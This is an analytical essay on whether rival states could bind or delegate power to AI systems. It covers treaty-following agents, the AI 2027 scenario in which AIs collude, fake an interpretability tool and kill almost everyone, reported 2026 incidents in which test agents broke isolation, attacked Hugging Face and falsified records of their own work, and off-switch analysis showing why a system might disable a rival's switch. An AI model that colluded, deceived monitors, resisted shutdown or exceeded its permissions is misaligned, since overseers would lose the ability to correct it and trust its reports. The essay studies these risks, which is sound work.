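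An agent might even argue that the treaty does not apply to it. Treaties bind states. An AI agent is not a state, and current law does not clearly make it a state official. The article proposes that the treaty name the agents it covers and declare that their acts count as acts of the state that deploys them. That would also stop A from blaming a breach on its software. Some lawyers object that, according to the UN's International Law Commission, an act of a state must involve some action or omission by a human being. The article responds that people choose, instruct and run these agents, which may be enough human involvement.

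### The same limit on a president or a director

Bounded obedience could also protect A's citizens from their own rulers. Here the owner is a president or a company director, and the agreed text forbids orders that would help him seize power. The general proposal for law-following AI emphasizes this case most, with agents taking over the work of government officials.

Two AI companies have published rules along these lines. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models forbids Claude to help any person or group seize extreme and illegitimate control over society, the armed forces or the economy. It also tells Claude to refuse to help concentrate power illegitimately, even if Anthropic asks. The reasoning resembles Forethought's. Past power grabs needed the cooperation of many people, who could hinder them by refusing, and Claude's refusal is meant to provide the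 same check. To judge whether power is legitimate, Claude should consider whether someone is gaining it by a fair process, remains answerable to courts, elections and the press, and acts openly. OpenAI's Model Spec has a broader rule against using the company's models to undermine human autonomy or erode participation in civic life.

Each company writes its own document and, unlike a party to a treaty, can change it alone, as Anthropic did with its promise to pause. Anthropic's constitution covers its general-access models and states that some specialised models do not fully fit it. A coup would probably depend on specialised military systems. Scale AI has marketed one such model, Defense Llama, as trained on material that includes the laws of war, but such training does not ensure that a model will refuse an order that breaks them.

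"Illegitimate" is also much harder to apply than "misreport". The cheating experiments suggest that models follow specific bans better than general principles, so a useful rule might forbid particular acts, such as helping to conceal troop movements from the legislature or training a secret loyalty into another model. But lists have gaps, and a plotter would look for them. He would also be unlikely to mention a coup, and would instead ask for a draft emergency decree, the names of officers with large debts, and a schedule for replacing the guards at the television station. A good test of these rules therefore has to use disguised requests, split into small pieces and spread over weeks, and check what an agent does with real tools as well as what it says in a chat.

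### The agent outside the treaty

State A could sign the treaty, make the agent that B's inspectors examine follow it, and run a second agent that doesn't. *Treaty-Following AI* describes a simple version of this problem, in which a state gives the forbidden task to another department's agents. The treaty could cover only agents in certain fields, every agent the state deploys, or every agent on its territory. The last option leaves the fewest loopholes but requires A to control its private companies too. A could do that through its own laws, and it could assign some treaty-following agents to monitor the others.

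None of this would reveal a copy on hidden machines, and C's original copy is an obvious candidate. Inspectors who could find a secret training run might still miss a secret agent, because running one takes far fewer chips. A's human hackers would also remain free to do what its agents refused, though far more slowly.

B would have some defense against a second, hidden agent, because the treaty would let B's own system find and repair flaws in B's networks. If the hidden agent attacked, it would face a defender of about the same skill. The two states could also borrow Baruch's rule for atomic plants and ban every unbound agent above a certain level of ability, so that finding one would be enough to prove a breach.

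## Handing the decisions to the system itself

A treaty-following agent refuses orders that the treaty forbids, but its owner still decides everything else. A and B could go further and give C's system delegated authority, which would let it make every decision within a mandate they set. Suppose an attack is spreading through B's hospitals, and the only quick way to stop it is to disconnect a large data centre in A for six hours. The system would weigh the patients against the data centre's customers and act. A's president could protest, but the system would not have to obey him.

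The argument for this starts from distrust of people:

1. Nobody can safely trust any human candidate with control of the system.
2. Rivals can nevertheless agree on a mandate for it.
3. Each rival can verify that the system has that mandate and no other.
4. The system will keep to the mandate as it grows more capable.
5. The result will be better than the best arrangement in which people share control.

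If only single holders are untrustworthy, A and B can divide the keys between them. A supporter of delegated authority therefore has to extend the first premise to groups, and argue that they also fail because their members collude, deadlock or sign things they do not understand. Groups do fail in these ways, but how often depends on the design, so much of the argument rests on the comparison in the fifth premise.

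### A ruler outside the agreement

Thomas Hobbes made the classic argument of this kind in *Leviathan* (1651). He thought that people with no common power over them cannot rely on one another's promises, because whoever keeps a promise first has no assurance that the other will do the same. Hobbes solved this commitment problem by having everyone agree with everyone else to obey one ruler, either a person or an assembly. The ruler is not a party to the agreement, so the subjects can never depose him for breaking it.

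Hobbes left the ruler out of the social contract because subjects could otherwise accuse him of breaching it, and somebody would have to judge the dispute. A judge who could enforce a verdict against the ruler would be the real sovereign, and without such a judge the two sides would go back to fighting. Hobbes admitted that life under such a ruler could be unpleasant, but he thought it far better than civil war. He also held that subjects owe obedience only while the ruler can protect them.

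John Locke replied in *Two Treatises of Government* (1689) that nobody would be foolish enough to escape polecats and foxes by letting lions eat him. He wrote that a person at the mercy of one man who commands 100,000 others is worse off than a person who faces 100,000 separate men. A could also end up worse off, because it now has to fear B, but after the handover it would have to fear a system with a permanent place in both countries' networks. Locke also objected that an absolute ruler judges his own disputes, so his subjects have nobody to appeal to. He thought people should give power only in trust, for limited purposes, and should be able to remove a legislature that betrayed the trust.

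Supporters of delegated authority hope to answer Locke's objection in a way that Hobbes could not. Hobbes's ruler had ambitions of his own, and nobody could look inside him or choose what he wanted. Engineers would design the AI system to have no ambitions beyond its mandate, and inspectors from A and B would check their work. Hobbes defended obedience to almost any ruler who kept the peace, while these supporters defend it only for a ruler that people have designed and checked. Their argument fails if people cannot design such a system or cannot check it.

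### What the mandate could contain

In *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky (2004) proposed the most ambitious mandate. In his example, Fred wants a diamond and asks for box A because he thinks the diamond is in it, but it is in box B. Giving him box A would respect his decision but defeat his purpose, which Yudkowsky called his volition. A helpful friend would give him box B, and a superintelligent AI would do the same kind of thing for all of humankind. It would work out what people would want if they knew more, thought faster, were more like the people they wish they were, and had grown up longer together. It would then act where those wishes agreed.

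Yudkowsky named three things that should make the AI more cautious about a predicted wish:

- Spread is how unpredictable the wish is, for instance because it depends on choices that people have not made yet.
- Muddle is how far the wish contradicts itself, as when someone would complain both if he got a banana and if he did not.
- Distance is how hard it would be to explain the wish to the person as he is now.

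The AI would weigh how strong and clear a preference is as well as how many people hold it, so a weak and muddled preference of 60% of humanity might lose to a strong and clear preference of 10%. It would need more agreement to steer people into a particular future than to keep them out of one. If people's wishes were too chaotic to predict, it would call a programmer or shut itself down instead of guessing.

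A and B might accept this mandate because it contains neither side's creed. Yudkowsky wanted to avoid giving anyone a motive to fight over the contents of the first superintelligence. He tested the idea by imagining terrorist programmers who are afraid of making a mistake in their own AI. They ask what advice they would give to an atheistic American Jew who was building one. Telling him to follow the Qur'an would be pointless because he would refuse. They could advise him to include the whole world's extrapolated wishes, and he could give them the same advice.

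But Yudkowsky's terrorists accept partly because they expect a wiser humankind to turn to Islam. If A and B hold opposing views and each signs because it expects everyone to end up agreeing with it, at least one of them is wrong, and their agreement might last only until they see the result. Yudkowsky considered appointing a "Last Judge", a tolerant person who would review the predicted outcome before the AI acted and answer yes or no. That could catch a disastrous error, but A and B would then fight over who the judge should be.

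People's wishes might also never converge, however much they learned. LessWrong Wiki's *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* lists this as one of the idea's two main problems, along with the great difficulty of building such a system. Yudkowsky's essay describes itself as obsolete, and he expected to revise the plan. He meant the extrapolation only as a starting point. It would determine what people wanted in its place, then rewrite or replace itself.

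Ben Goertzel, an AI researcher, thought that Yudkowsky's ideas would need astounding breakthroughs. Goertzel (2011), in *Does Humanity Need an AI Nanny?*, suggested a system that would keep the world safe while people worked out what they wanted. It would be about as far above people in intelligence as people are above apes. It would watch the world through surveillance networks and act through a huge force of robots, with these built-in goals:

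- It would strongly resist changing its own goals or quickly raising its own intelligence.
- It would help to end disease, involuntary death and shortages of basic goods.
- It would stop people from developing technologies that threatened its other goals.
- It would avoid actions that a strong majority of people would oppose if they knew of them in advance.
- It would listen to thoughtful people who believed that it had misread its goals.
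- It would hand control to a more intelligent AI within 200 years.

Goertzel disliked the idea of an AI nanny but compared it to government, which he found odious though necessary. In his 2012 paper, *Should Humanity Build a Global AI Nanny to Delay the Singularity*, he also considered a nanny that would permanently prevent runaway AI progress.

Rivals could agree on ending disease more easily than on the ultimate wishes of humankind. But the rule about majorities would give little protection to a small state. If B had 2% of the world's people, a strong majority of humanity might not mind the system cutting off B's electricity. The ban on threatening technologies would also cover anything that let B disconnect itself from the system. And somebody would have to install the nanny. Goertzel thought the most powerful governments could cooperate to install it, or one party could do so without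 asking the rest. In the second case, that party would briefly have the sole control that the arrangement was supposed to prevent.

Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon objected that building a safe nanny AI would require solving most of the problems of building a safe superintelligence, according to GreaterWrong's *Nanny AI*. Goertzel thought the nanny would be much easier, because the hardest problem is keeping an AI's goals fixed while it redesigns itself, and his system would hardly redesign itself. That would make it easier for the system to keep to its mandate, but it would not help if the engineers got the mandate wrong at the start, since the system would already control the robots. Goertzel answered only "Oops" to the possibility that someone finds a fatal flaw just after the launch, when nobody can undo the mistake.

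### Consensus-1

If A and B agree on a mandate and build a system together, they still have to check that it has this mandate and no other. *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes a fictional scenario in which such a check could fail. In the ending where nobody slows down, the United States relies on an AI called Agent-5 and China on one called DeepCent-2. Both have goals that their makers did not intend. Each tells its own country's military that the other side is building terrifying weapons, and by 2029 both countries are heavily armed.

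The two governments then make peace. They agree to replace both AIs with a single successor, Consensus-1, which the two AIs proposed and design together. Consensus-1 is meant to want both countries, and everyone else, to flourish. International monitors watch as the United States replaces Agent-5 with Consensus-1 on all its chips, and China follows a similar procedure.

The deal is a sham. DeepCent-2 had recognised in 2028 that Agent-5 was doing what DeepCent-2 would do in the same position, and the two had agreed to support each other against people. Consensus-1 is their compromise, so it inherits the unintended goals of both. It also has no rival left, and in mid-2030 it kills almost everyone.

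The governments in the story had to establish that every chip ran the agreed program and that the program had the agreed goals. Monitors could watch what the chips ran, and a digital fingerprint could confirm that it was the agreed program, but nobody could confirm the program's goals. In late 2027, the company that built Agent-5 could still read all its own code but no longer understood it. Agent-5 had also built a fake tool for reading a model's thoughts. The tool gave correct results in every test case, then wrongly reported that the model's thoughts were harmless.

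Inspection between rivals usually works because each side gains by exposing the other's tricks. An engineer from B, for example, has a strong reason to look for a back door that benefits A. In the story, though, both sides' inspectors relied on machines that shared an interest in deceiving them. If A and B had their own AIs design and check the joint system, they would need a way to show that the two AIs were not colluding.

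Good behaviour afterwards might not prove that the system is loyal either. Consensus-1 helps to cure most diseases and end poverty, and people trust it more with each week that passes without treachery. Suppose officials begin with a 50% belief that such a system is loyal. If a disloyal system would be certain to behave well for the first year, they learn nothing from a good first year and should still believe 50%. If half of all disloyal systems would reveal themselves in that time, officials should raise their estimate to 67% after a good year. A clean record is therefore weaker evidence of loyalty when a disloyal system is more likely to wait before acting.

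The scenario assumes that the AIs are disloyal, so it can't show how often that would happen. Its other ending includes some better checks. There the American company brings in several dozen outside researchers, who take frozen copies of a suspect model from different weeks, keep them apart and ask them all the same questions. The copies contradict one another. The company then builds a replacement that reasons in ordinary English, so that people can follow its thinking. The replacement speeds up AI research by a factor of 20, compared with 70 for the suspect model.

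A and B could likewise ask for a system simple enough for people to follow and testing tools that no advanced AI had built. They would give up some capability in return for evidence, which still might not persuade them. In the same ending, the United States and China consider several agreements in December 2027. Their engineers think the technical means of enforcement would probably work, but neither government is convinced that the other could not cheat, so they reach no agreement.

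### What AI agents did in 2026

Goertzel thought that people worry too much about whether a system with the right mandate would keep to it. He argued that the saying "power corrupts" describes human psychology, not intelligence in general, and that a system built to pursue certain goals has no reason to replace them with greed. The AI agents of 2026 had much narrower mandates, usually to complete one task within set limits, and some did not keep to them.

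In July 2026 OpenAI was testing the hacking skills of tens of thousands of agents, which it meant to keep isolated from one another. Staff from the AI safety organisations METR and Redwood Research later investigated. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports that about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, even though they recognised that the attack was outside their assigned tasks.

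Many of the agents had received tasks that were accidentally impossible, and METR concluded that the agents attacked mainly to find out how an automated scorer would judge them. They do not seem to have been seeking power over anyone, but they did try to falsify the records of their own work, and succeeded in small ways in about 7% of the transcripts the investigators evaluated. Inspectors from A and B would have to rely on records like these to check whether a system was keeping to its mandate.

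The investigators had six days at OpenAI and used AI agents, which were often unreliable, for much of the reading. They concentrated on a single week. Redwood Research notes that agents had been using unauthorised message boards in training since May, which was outside the investigation's scope. It estimates that GPT-5.6 Sol accounted for only about 5% of the activity. Other models were also involved, including an internal one that OpenAI described as highly persistent.

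Later that month something similar happened to AISI, the British government's AI Security Institute. It ran 122 tests of hacking skill on seven models. In 10 of the tests, or about 8%, agents took unsanctioned action on the live internet. They took 19 such actions against real people and organisations, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. According to the institute's technical report, quoted by the programmer Simon Willison, the attempts failed and no real-world harm is known to have resulted. The institute was unsure how far the model realised that its targets were real.

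Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again* reports that no agent broke out of its test environment, and that the institute had deliberately given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' safety filters. The results therefore show how the models behaved without some of their usual restraints, which matters for delegated authority because a system that nobody can overrule has to restrain itself.

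The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* reports that METR has documented dozens more such incidents across all the major AI companies.

This record is strong evidence against giving any present system authority over power grids, but weaker evidence about later systems, because nobody had trained these agents to govern and their tests rewarded them for breaking into computers. The gap between Mythos 5 and the other models in the British tests may mean that training makes a large difference, although some of the gap could be due to chance or to how many runs each model had. Better training may produce agents that stay within their limits almost every time.

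An AI that keeps to its mandate almost every time may still not be reliable enough to rule. If Goertzel's nanny had a 0.1% chance of abandoning its mandate each year, the chance of it doing so within 200 years would be 1 − 0.999²⁰⁰, or about 18%. Keeping that chance to 10% would require a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,900, which testing alone could not establish. Testers would need about 5,700 years of operation without a failure to be 95% confident of it. They could run thousands of copies side by side for a year or two, but only in conditions they had thought to test. And if the system grew more capable after the handover, the copies would no longer be a good guide to its behavior.

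### Comparing the two risks

Letting the system make the decisions could be dangerous and still be the better choice, if having people share control would be more dangerous. Suppose a system given this authority has a 10% chance of failing, and failure is the worst outcome, with a loss of 1. Delegation then has an expected loss of 0.10. Suppose also that under the best arrangement for sharing control, there is a 30% chance that some person or group captures the system. If the loss from capture is 0.5, sharing has an expected loss of 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, so delegation is better. If the loss from capture is only 0.2, the expected loss falls to 0.06 and sharing is better. With these probabilities, the two options are equal when capture is a third as bad as a failure of the system.

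Small changes to the assumptions can reverse the result:

| Assumptions | Expected loss, delegated | Expected loss, shared | Better |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capture costs 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.15 | Delegated |
| Capture costs 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.06 | Shared |
| Capture costs 0.5, with a separate 10% chance that someone has hidden a loyalty in the delegated system | 0.15 | 0.15 | Equal |
| Capture costs 0.2, with a separate 5% chance that the shared system itself fails | 0.10 | 0.11 | Delegated |
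| Capture costs 0.5 but has only a 3% chance | 0.10 | 0.015 | Shared |

The third and fourth rows add two risks that the simple comparison leaves out. Someone may have captured the machine during training, so handing it the decisions does not rule out human capture. The machine can also fail under shared control, although people who can overrule it have a better chance of limiting the damage. The 30% in the last row is high for a good shared arrangement. In the earlier example of seven independent keyholders, a rule of four keys let only 0.27% of attempts at misuse succeed. Real keyholders are less independent, but a supporter of delegation would have to show that they are bad enough to make 30% realistic.

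The harm done by a takeover depends on who takes over. *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (Davidson, 2025) compares a person who uses AI to take over the world with an AI that takes over for itself. Davidson calls it a rough research note and leans towards thinking that the AI would be less bad. He reasons that evolution rewarded people for selfishness whenever they could get away with it, while developers reward models for being kind and honest and can watch them throughout their training. He therefore expects the average AI to live up to human moral standards better than the average person does.

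Davidson expects a person who takes over the world to be unusually self-obsessed and perhaps vengeful or sadistic, though such a person might behave better once he had nothing left to gain by cruelty. An AI that takes over would be one whose training had failed, but Davidson thinks the failure would mostly concern its willingness to accept correction, and that it might still have fairly good values. He also expects it to avoid some disastrous blunders, although a human ruler who took an AI's advice could avoid them too. But people know roughly what other people want, and an AI's wishes could be much stranger.

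A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Human Takeover Might Be Worse than AI Takeover* recalled that several people had earlier reached the opposite conclusion, that human takeover was probably better in expectation. If Davidson is right, the harm from capture is at least 1, and delegation is better by 0.10 to 0.30 or more. If those people are right, the harm from capture is less than 1, but delegation is still better unless that harm is below a third. So which takeover is worse may matter less than the probabilities of 10% and 30%, and nobody has reliable estimates of either probability.

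In his January 2025 note, Davidson expected future models to do most of their later training on automated tasks with automated scores, which would reward getting the job done more than kindness. He thought an AI with such drives might waste much of the future if it took over. The incidents of 2026 fit this warning. The agents in July attacked a company to learn about an automated scorer. Davidson's comparison also concerns AIs that seize power, and seizing power would be a sign of bad training. Having power would not be such a sign in A and B's system, because they would have given it that power.

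### Whoever trains it

Somebody has to write the mandate and train the system to follow it, and whoever does may go on ruling through it. Suppose the mandate tells C's system to "protect essential services in both countries equally", and the trainers turn this into thousands of worked examples. If the examples treat banks as essential but not ports, and B depends on its ports, B will lose many close decisions for decades without anyone in A giving an order.

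Yudkowsky accepted part of this objection. He wrote that handing the decision to humanity is itself a decision, and that the method of extrapolation could change the result. His programmers would get no larger vote than anyone else. He compared their remaining influence to that of a bird chirping outside their window, since small causes can have large effects. But C's engineers, unlike a bird, might have an interest in the outcome. Yudkowsky's programmers would also choose whose wishes to count at the start. He would begin with the people alive now and let them decide whether to count chimpanzees' wishes too.

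Goertzel considered a cruder problem, a secret override that makes the nanny obey its builders. He argued that the builders would have good reason not to add one, since anyone who suspected it existed might capture and torture them for the password. That would deter them only if they expected others to suspect it. His proposal that an open, international and democratic project build the system is a better safeguard. States A and B could each write half the training examples and test the other's half before either accepted the system. But if they could cooperate that much, they might also be able to run a joint institution and keep the final say.

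People who write a constitution also have power over later generations, but later judges and voters can reinterpret and amend it. A system that strongly resists changes to its goals, as Goertzel's would, keeps its trainers' interpretation after the trainers die. Kokotajlo and colleagues borrow C. S. Lewis's word "conditioners" for people who can shape their descendants in this way. In the Consensus-1 ending, the conditioners are the misaligned AIs. In the other ending, they are the members of the fictional Oversight Committee, so an AI that obeys its makers does not remove the problem.

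### A kind master

Even if the mandate is fair, the system follows it, and people in both countries become safer and richer, some philosophers would still object. They think the way people are ruled matters as well as the results.

In *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016), John Danaher argued that rule by algorithm threatens the legitimacy of public decisions. He adapted David Estlund's argument that knowing the right answer does not by itself give experts the right to rule. Danaher worried that algorithms can become too complex for people to follow, leaving citizens unable to take part in decisions or understand the reasons for them. After the system disconnected the data centre in A, the centre's owners would want to know why. If the true answer involved millions of interacting estimates, they would get either an explanation they could not follow or a simplified one they could not check.

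A defender can reply that citizens already accept decisions they do not understand, such as a central bank's interest rates. But economists outside the bank can understand and criticise those decisions, and a legislature can change the bank's instructions. The system could perhaps explain its decisions better than any central banker, and B could have an independent AI check the explanation. Danaher doubted that people could successfully resist such algorithms or adapt to them without giving up other things they value in public decisions.

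Philip Pettit's account of freedom leads to a more basic objection. In *Republicanism* (1997) he argued that a slave with a kind master is still unfree, because the master could interfere whenever he liked, even if he never does. Pettit called this domination. On this view, the people of A and B could be unfree under a system that had never harmed them.

The obvious reply is that the system, unlike a master, could not do whatever it liked. Pettit did not count interference as arbitrary if something forced it to follow the interests and ideas of the people affected, and a reliable mandate might force the system to follow them. If A's government can shut off B's water, the people of B are already dominated, and a neutral system might leave them freer. The strength of this reply depends on the evidence that the system will keep to its mandate.

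Yudkowsky instead replied that humanity would never be handing its future to an "external god", because the AI would be carrying out people's own wishes. But he warned people against using this reasoning on each other. In his example, if Fred has heard the argument and still disagrees, a friend should accept that, because people are too ready to interfere in others' lives for their own good. Yudkowsky thought that different precautions applied to a machine powerful enough to grant any wish. But if the system overruled Fred based on what a wiser Fred would want, the actual Fred would have no way to object.

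Pettit's later test, in *On the People's Terms* (2012), is harder for the system to pass because it asks whether the people affected control the power themselves. He gave the example of someone who wants to drink less and gives a friend the key to the drinks cupboard, telling him to return it only at 24 hours' notice. The friend can refuse him a drink tonight without dominating him, because the drinker made the rule and can end the arrangement tomorrow. A and B could likewise let the system overrule them during an attack without being dominated by it, as long as they could take back its authority afterwards.

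## Stopping, amending and taking back a delegated mandate

The drinker in Pettit's example can get his key back at a day's notice. States A and B would want three rights of this kind over a system that decides for them:

- A right to halt lets its holder stop some or all of the system's acts for a while. The mandate stays in force, and the system carries on under it when the halt ends.
- A right to amend lets its holder change the mandate. The system keeps its authority but decides under the new text.
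- A right to revoke lets its holder end the delegation, after which people make the decisions again.

If the system is about to disconnect a hospital by mistake, only a halt is quick enough. If the mandate protects banks but omits ports, halting the system won't protect the ports, so someone has to amend the mandate. An amendment won't help if the system has stopped following the mandate, in which case A and B have to revoke its authority. The rights to halt, amend and revoke have to be reserved for exceptional cases, because otherwise officials would in effect be making the decisions again.

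### Too easy or too hard to change

If A's government could amend the mandate alone, it could change "protect essential services in both countries" to "protect essential services in A" overnight. B would be relying on A's promise again, so delegation would not have solved the commitment problem.

A mandate that nobody can amend removes this danger, but any mistakes in it become permanent. Suppose B loses 1 unit a year because of the missing ports. With the earlier discount factor of 0.9, B loses a total of 10 units if nobody ever corrects the mistake, but only 1.9 if someone corrects it after two years.

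Requiring both signatures would stop A from rewriting the text on its own, but it would also let A veto the correction of any mistake that benefits it. In this case, A may gain some trade while B's ports go unprotected. The two states could let a tribunal correct the text where it contradicts the mandate's stated purpose, but each would then have to trust the tribunal.

### The off-switch game

A right to halt is worth little if the system prevents people from using it. A system needs no survival instinct to do that, because it cannot finish its task once someone has switched it off. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, asked when a machine would have reason to leave its switch alone. In their game, a robot wants to do what is best for a human but is unsure what that is. It is considering an act worth U to the human, and it has three options:

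1. It can act at once without asking, which gives the human U.
2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can propose the act and wait. The human then either allows the act, which is worth U, or switches the robot off, which is worth 0.

A rational human who knows U will allow the act if U is positive and stop it if U is negative. Waiting is therefore worth the average of U with every negative value replaced by 0, written E[max(U, 0)]. This is never less than max(E[U], 0), the value of the better of the other two options.

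Suppose the act is worth +10 with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting without asking has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting has an expected value of 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the robot does better by 4 if it leaves the switch alone. This gain comes entirely from the robot's uncertainty. If it were 99% sure that the act was good, it would gain only 0.1 by waiting (9.9 instead of 9.8), and if it were certain, it would gain nothing.

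Human mistakes can cancel the gain from waiting. If the human chooses wrongly with probability e, waiting is worth 6 − 10e, which is more than 2 only if e is below 40%. A robot that is 99% sure should wait only for a human who errs less than 1% of the time. In both cases, the robot should defer only to someone less likely to be wrong than it is. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which should not give the toddler an off switch. They assume people err mostly when little is at stake, but *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) extends the result to any pattern of beliefs and errors.

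Engineers could give the robot a stronger reason to wait by making it more doubtful than its evidence warrants, but this would make it less useful, especially if it had many options. The result also assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the human. If it had another source, it might disable the switch, learn about U from that source and then decide. C's system, which sees inside two countries' networks, would have many other sources.

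### When the principals are rivals

The game has one human, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues left adding a second to future work. Suppose the act is to close a hole in A's banking software that B's spies have been using. If the repair works, A gains 12 and B loses 2, for a joint gain of 10. If it brings down A's payment system, A loses 12 and B gains 2 because some customers move to B's banks, for a joint loss of 10. The probabilities are again 0.6 and 0.4, and both states can tell beforehand which case they are in.

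If B holds the switch, B will stop the repair when the repair would work and allow it when it would do harm. The joint value is 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × (−10) = −4, so A and B together would be better off without the system.

| Who can stop the act | If it is good | If it is bad | Joint value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 2 |
| An impartial, informed stopper | Goes ahead | Stopped | 6 |
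| B alone | Stopped | Goes ahead | −4 |
| A alone | Goes ahead | Stopped | 6 |
| Either A or B | Stopped | Stopped | 0 |
| Only A and B together | Goes ahead | Goes ahead | 2 |

A's switch works well here only because A has most at stake. If the repair were to B's banks, the positions would be reversed and A's switch would be worth −4. Giving each state its own switch stops every action, and requiring both to agree before stopping one is no better than having no switch, because they never agree. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) considers a single human who has several utility functions in mind and so cannot rank some outcomes. A committee drawn from A and B would often have the same difficulty. If an impartial party held the switch and was wrong 20% of the time, the joint value would still be 4.

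A system that knew these figures and wanted the best joint result would have a reason to disable B's switch. It could even treat B's attempt to stop the repair as evidence that the repair was good. The doubt that makes a machine defer to a single human therefore does not make it defer to one of several rivals it serves. Engineers could try to make the system obey every command to stop, regardless of what it inferred from the command, but then the result would depend entirely on who held the switch.

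Payments could correct B's incentives. Suppose B receives 3 if it allows an act that turns out well and pays 3 if it allows one that turns out badly. After these payments, B would gain 1 from allowing the good act and lose 1 from allowing the bad one, so it would stop only the bad one and the joint value would return to 6. But an impartial judge would have to decide afterwards which acts had been good, and B might refuse to pay.

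### Who may switch off network defence

Neither A nor B alone should be able to switch off the whole defence. The danger is greater than in the example, because B could halt the system and then attack A's power grid while nobody was repairing the grid's flaws.

Each state could safely have the right to halt most acts inside its own networks. If B stopped repairs to its own banks' computers, B would suffer most of the harm. But criminals could use the unrepaired computers to attack A, so A would need the right to block traffic from those computers.

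Someone impartial should be able to stop acts that help one country at the other's expense, such as disconnecting a data centre in country A to save hospitals in country B. A panel of engineers from other countries could do this, and requiring several of them to agree would guard against one corrupt member. They would need constant access to the system's logs and would sometimes have only minutes to decide. A halt should leave finished repairs in place and keep simple defences running, because cutting the system's electricity would expose both countries at once.

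### Code that nobody was supposed to control

People have built programs meant to run without anyone in charge. One example is The DAO, an investment fund made of smart contracts, which are programs that move money automatically when their conditions are met. It ran on Ethereum, a blockchain, which is a public ledger that many independent computers maintain together. In June 2016 an attacker used a flaw in The DAO's code to drain much of its money, and the contracts carried out each withdrawal as the code specified.

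Fortune (2016) reported that no controlling authority could return the stolen money, so a group of friendly hackers called Robin Hood tried to steal it back, with partial success. The remaining option was a hard fork, a change to the ledger's rules that takes effect only on computers whose operators adopt it. In *To fork or not to fork*, Wilcke (2016) wrote for the Ethereum Foundation that neither the foundation nor "any other single entity" could make this decision. An online vote would set the default in one of the main programs for running the network, and the change would soon become impractical.

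On 20 July the fork moved about 12 million ether, Ethereum's currency, into a contract from which investors could withdraw their share. Roughly 85% of miners, who then maintained the ledger, worked on the changed version (Buterin, 2016, *Hard Fork Completed*). Others kept the original ledger running as Ethereum Classic, whose declaration of independence promised a blockchain free from "censorship, fraud or third party interference". Everyone who had held ether before the split now had both currencies, and the foundation put its resources into the changed ledger (Buterin, 2016, *Onward from the Hard Fork*).

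No single person controlled Ethereum, but enough developers, miners and users acting together could amend it, even though the fund's contracts gave them no right to do so. Those who objected could leave with a complete copy of the ledger. A and B could not split this way, because two systems with different mandates cannot both run the same power grid.

Tornado Cash came closer to having no one in control. *Van Loon v. Department of the Treasury* (Willett, 2024), a US appeals court ruling, describes it as a set of Ethereum contracts that hides who is paying whom. Users deposit a fixed sum in a shared pool, receive a password, and later withdraw the same sum to another account. The developers could change the pools' code until 2020, when they gave up that power in a ceremony with more than 1,100 participants. That left at least twenty contracts that nobody could alter or remove.

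One user donated to Ukraine through Tornado Cash's pools so that Russian hackers would not target him, but thieves used the pools too. The US government imposed sanctions on Tornado Cash in August 2022. The U.S. Department of the Treasury's *U.S. Treasury Sanctions Notorious Virtual Currency Mixer Tornado Cash* (2022) put the money laundered through it since 2019 at over $7 billion, including more than $455 million stolen by Lazarus Group, a team of North Korean state hackers.

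The pools kept running, and the North Koreans could still withdraw their money. In November 2024 the appeals court ruled that the Treasury had exceeded its powers. The law allowed the Treasury to block property, and the court held that code cannot be property if nobody can change it, remove it or keep others from using it. Willett wrote that the developers could not shut off the pools the way an owner can unplug a vending machine. He acknowledged the "real-world downsides" of technology beyond the reach of sanctions and left it to Congress to address them.

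The U.S. government dropped its sanctions on Tornado Cash on 21 March 2025, according to the Treasury Department's *Notice* (2025) to the trial court. It was still concerned about North Korean hacking, *US scraps sanctions on Tornado Cash* reports. Prosecutors could still pursue individuals. In August 2025 a jury convicted Roman Storm, a Tornado Cash developer, of conspiring to run an unlicensed money-transmitting business, but could not agree on charges of laundering money and violating sanctions, according to Protos' *DOJ seeks October retrial for Tornado Cash dev Roman Storm*.

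After the 2020 ceremony, no bribe or threat could make the developers change the pools. This gave users the kind of assurance that A and B want from each other, but it gave thieves the same assurance. The Ethereum community could still, in principle, have rewritten the ledger to disable the pools, as it had done to rescue The DAO's investors. Developers now face a dilemma, according to Bloomberg Law's *‘Smart Contracts’ Ruling Forces a Blockchain Development Rethink*, because some legislation requires contracts that people can amend, but such contracts may fall under the sanctions law again.

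Both cases are imperfect guides to an AI system with a mandate. A pool pays whoever supplies the right password, and inspectors can read that rule in advance, though the flaw in The DAO shows they may misjudge what a rule allows. C's system would have to decide what counts as an "essential service", so its conduct could change even if the text of its mandate did not. To prevent that, engineers would also have to freeze the system's weights, and it would then fall behind new methods of attack. But an AI that understood The DAO's purpose might have refused to hand the fund to a thief.

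The contracts also could not resist the fork by hiding copies of themselves or persuading miners to vote against it, whereas an advanced AI might do both. But a large AI system needs data centres, so whoever has troops near them can stop it more easily than anyone could stop Ethereum, which runs on computers in many countries.

### Whether people could still take the power back

An arrangement is locked in when it can no longer be changed, even if nearly everyone wants to change it. *AGI and Lock-in* (Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman, 2022) examines whether AGI could make institutions far more stable than any in history. It discusses causes of past instability, including foreign intervention, ageing and death, and new technologies or social changes that favoured different values. AGI might remove many of these causes by preserving an institution's goals exactly, carrying them out faithfully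 and preventing disruption. The paper treats whether this would be good, and how likely it is, as separate questions.

In an interview quoted in *What is lock in*, Finnveden defines lock-in more broadly, counting any property of the world that will very probably last for a very long time. That would include a mandate people kept for 300 years because they liked it. The danger for A and B is being unable to change a mandate they have come to hate.

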